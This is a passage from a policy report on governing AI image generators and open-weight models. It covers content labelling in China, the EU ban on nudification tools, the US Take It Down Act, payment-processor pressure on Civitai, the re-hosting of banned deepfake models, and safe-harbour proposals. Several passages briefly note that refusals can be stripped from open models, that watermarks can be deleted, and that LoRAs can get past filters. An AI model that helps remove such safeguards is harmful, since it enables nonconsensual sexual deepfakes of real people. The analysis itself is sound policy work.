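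China has gone further since 1 September 2025. AI services must put hidden information in the files they generate and, in most cases, add a label that people can see or hear. They can leave out that label if a user asks, but must then keep a record for six months. Social platforms must look for the hidden information and warn viewers, and app stores must check an app's labelling before listing it. China first required labels on potentially confusing synthetic content in January 2023, before most Western companies labelled anything, so its rules did not come from an American company's default.

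The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from the duty to label generated images. Images may still be unlabelled even if the developer complies. For example, Stable Diffusion's original code added an invisible watermark to each image, but anyone who ran the code could delete that step.

### Laws against sexual deepfakes

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't require the makers of image generators to install filters, and victims can use it to request the removal of images but not of downloadable models.

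The EU went after the tools. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted about six months after Grok posted millions of sexualised images, bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A developer breaks it in either of two ways:

- It releases a system intended for making such material.
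- It releases a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly makes such material without "significant technical modification", and it has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

The regulation's preamble gives examples of suitable measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting uses and detecting abuse. OpenAI had applied all of these except refusal training to DALL-E 2 in 2022. The preamble also says that measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A better filter at one company can therefore raise the legal standard for its rivals. The state of the art could stagnate if the leading companies stop improving their filters, but the requirement to show results limits how far they could let protection weaken.

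What counts as a significant modification matters a lot for open-weight developers. Retraining a model on hundreds of explicit photographs probably counts, but downloading a ready-made LoRA and loading it with two clicks may not, and many people make these images that way. The preamble says regulators should consider whether a system is open-source when deciding which corrections are reasonable after an abuse comes to light.

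The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined €700 million, which makes *L* large even if *p* is small. But *p* will vary by country. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

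### What private companies can block

Several kinds of business stand between a developer and the public, and each can cut off a different part of the trade.

| Gatekeeper | What it can block | What it can't reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-hosting site | Uploads, downloads and search results on its own site | Copies on other sites or on people's computers |
| App store | Phone apps built on a model | Websites, and programs from elsewhere |
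| Cloud provider | Services that run on its servers | Models on users' own machines |
| Payment network | Card purchases and subscriptions | Free downloads and most cryptocurrency payments |

These companies don't always enforce their own rules. Google's app store bars apps that claim to undress people. But *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users through their platforms.

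Payment firms have unusual power because a website can replace its cloud provider more easily than it can do without Visa and Mastercard. The card networks set rules for banks and processors, which impose them on merchants. Since 2021, for example, Mastercard has required sites that sell adult material to have proof of the age and consent of the people in it, which a site full of AI models that imitate celebrities does not have.

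### The pressure on Civitai

Civitai, where Hawkins and colleagues had counted more than 34,000 models of celebrities, had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studied the site's "bounties", which are paid requests for other users to make a model or a picture. Of the 4,847 bounties in the study, 323 were for deepfakes of real people. Some of these were explicit, which Civitai's rules prohibited.

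Pressure from payment firms led Civitai to change its rules within a month. In late April 2025, the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes. It also stopped users from earning money with content about real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. This did not satisfy the card processor, which cut the site off in May.

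On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Its *Policy Update* (2025) described the removal as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, and the Take It Down Act had become law three days earlier. Still, the announcement is unusually direct evidence of why a company changed its policy. OpenAI had restricted realistic pictures of real people since 2022, but Civitai had not followed its example in the two and a half years before the announcement.

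Civitai's ban was much broader than any of these laws. It covered harmless pictures of politicians as well as pornography, so it also removed tools for satire. Payment firms can impose such a rule without holding a public debate or offering an appeal. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a rival site, Tensor.Art, soon restricted pornography and celebrity models too. Tensor.Art called the restrictions temporary and blamed payment processors.

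### What happened to the banned models

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Its users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, under names such as "Test model". A separate website let people search for the disguised copies by celebrity. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some copies stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

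Hugging Face could have found many of these copies automatically. Each file has a hash, a long number calculated from its contents, so identical files have identical hashes. Researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of the deleted models' hashes, which a hosting site could check against its own files. This check works even if an uploader has renamed the file, but not if they have changed its contents slightly.

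Two larger studies followed in 2026. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosting and archive sites for image models that their makers advertised for uses that major sites restrict. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. About 12% of these had been banned from their original site but were still available through one archive. That archive added 79% of its April 2025 entries on the 24th, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration. It may have been one bulk copy by archivists rather than thousands of separate decisions, but the models remained available either way.

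The total is a poor measure of deepfakes because over a third of the models imitated copyrighted characters or otherwise infringed intellectual property, and only 935 imitated real people. The search relied on keywords, so it would have missed models with disguised names.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts over 41 days from late January 2026 from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request sexual deepfakes. Users shared links to 1,451 explicit models, nearly all through a single archive. Of the models shared through that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available from another link. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosting sites should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication.

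They also found that 56% of the deepfakes showed people who were not celebrities. Newer tools can undress or animate someone from a single photograph, so an abuser no longer needs a model trained on that person. Civitai's ban had no effect on this method.

None of these figures shows whether people made fewer deepfakes after the ban. Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month, and many of them would not join a Discord channel to find a deleted file. The ban probably reduced casual abuse if *d*, the share of would-be misusers who seek out the least protected tool, is well below one, as the Grok episode suggested. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found only a brief rise in the sharing of deepfake tools on 4chan that summer, which suggests that some users moved there but that there was no large, lasting shift.

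### Who escapes the rules

The American disclosure laws probably miss most Chinese open-weight models, because they apply only above 10²⁶ training operations. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. DeepSeek's V4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold after

10²⁶ / (6 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 340 trillion tokens

Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens to train its Qwen3 models in 2025. Unless DeepSeek used far more, or used an enormous amount of computation in later training, V4 falls outside both state laws. The EU presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. V4 would reach that threshold at 34 trillion tokens, so it could well qualify under the EU rule.

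The federal government leaves a similar gap. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, including Chinese ones that American start-ups use widely.

People who alter a model usually have no disclosure duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the change took more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The ban on undressing tools has no such threshold, but a regulator can fine an uploader only if it can identify them.

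Hosting sites have a better chance of reaching these people than governments do, because a few accounts do much of the copying. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded them, and found that 62% of the repositories with these files had no model card. Refusing bulk uploads that lack a description would slow this archiving and inconvenience few honest developers. Copies on other sites would remain, as they have for uncensored language models.

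### A safe harbour for open developers

A developer that releases weights can't control what other people do with them. If courts held it responsible for every misuse, it might stop releasing models, but if it were never responsible, it would have little reason to spend money on safeguards. A safe harbour is a compromise that protects the developer from liability for other people's misuse if it has taken a set list of precautions.

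AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German non-profit that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, made a similar proposal while the EU was drafting its ban on undressing tools. It argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable for jailbreaks or misuse by third parties, as long as their systems don't explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. The final regulation partly does this by exempting makers of general systems whose safeguards are reasonable and adequate. Public Knowledge (2024), an American advocacy group, had already discussed a safe harbour for open models based on certification and testing. The RISE Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, proposed limiting developers' liability in exchange for disclosure, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.

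The White House's proposal would require less of developers in return. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* reports that the proposal would stop states from holding developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". As described, this protection doesn't depend on developers taking any precautions, so it would lower *L* for careful and careless developers alike.

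Critics object that even a conditional safe harbour could weaken other rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), assessing a different plan proposed by a leading AI developer, argued that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, would give a company's other obligations consequences. A fixed list of precautions can also go out of date. The tugboat company would have won its case if a statute had listed the equipment a tug needed and left out radios.

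The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes the opposite of a safe harbour: a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove that an AI model was defective, and if several such developers had contributed to it, a victim could claim the full amount from any of them. The bill also assigns responsibility for open-weight releases. It would give American companies a strong incentive to be careful, but a Chinese developer with no American assets could ignore a US judgment, and an anonymous uploader could not pay it.

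Which precautions a law requires matters more than its legal form. A safe harbour that required only refusal training would reward developers for a protection that users can remove in minutes. A safe harbour would achieve more if it required developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data and to test the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Other proposals would pay developers for safer open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that banning open weights would leave the market to China. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and favour such models in its purchasing. He also suggests that closed developers sell the right to distil their models. A buyer could then ask for training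 examples that include refusals, which the campaigns against Claude had little reason to collect.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving leading American developers an antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would promise to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The exemption might also make it easier for rivals to agree on safety defaults instead of waiting for one another to set an example. But a fixed schedule would put pressure on the evaluators to approve each release, and developers could not recall the weights of a model approved by mistake.

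Hedlin's plan and the Manhattan Institute's both depend on users preferring the safer American models to Chinese ones. Businesses might prefer them if the price and quality were right. Someone who wants help with an attack would still choose GLM-5.3 or an uncensored variant, so these plans would do more to improve the use-weighted measure than to improve the weakest follower.
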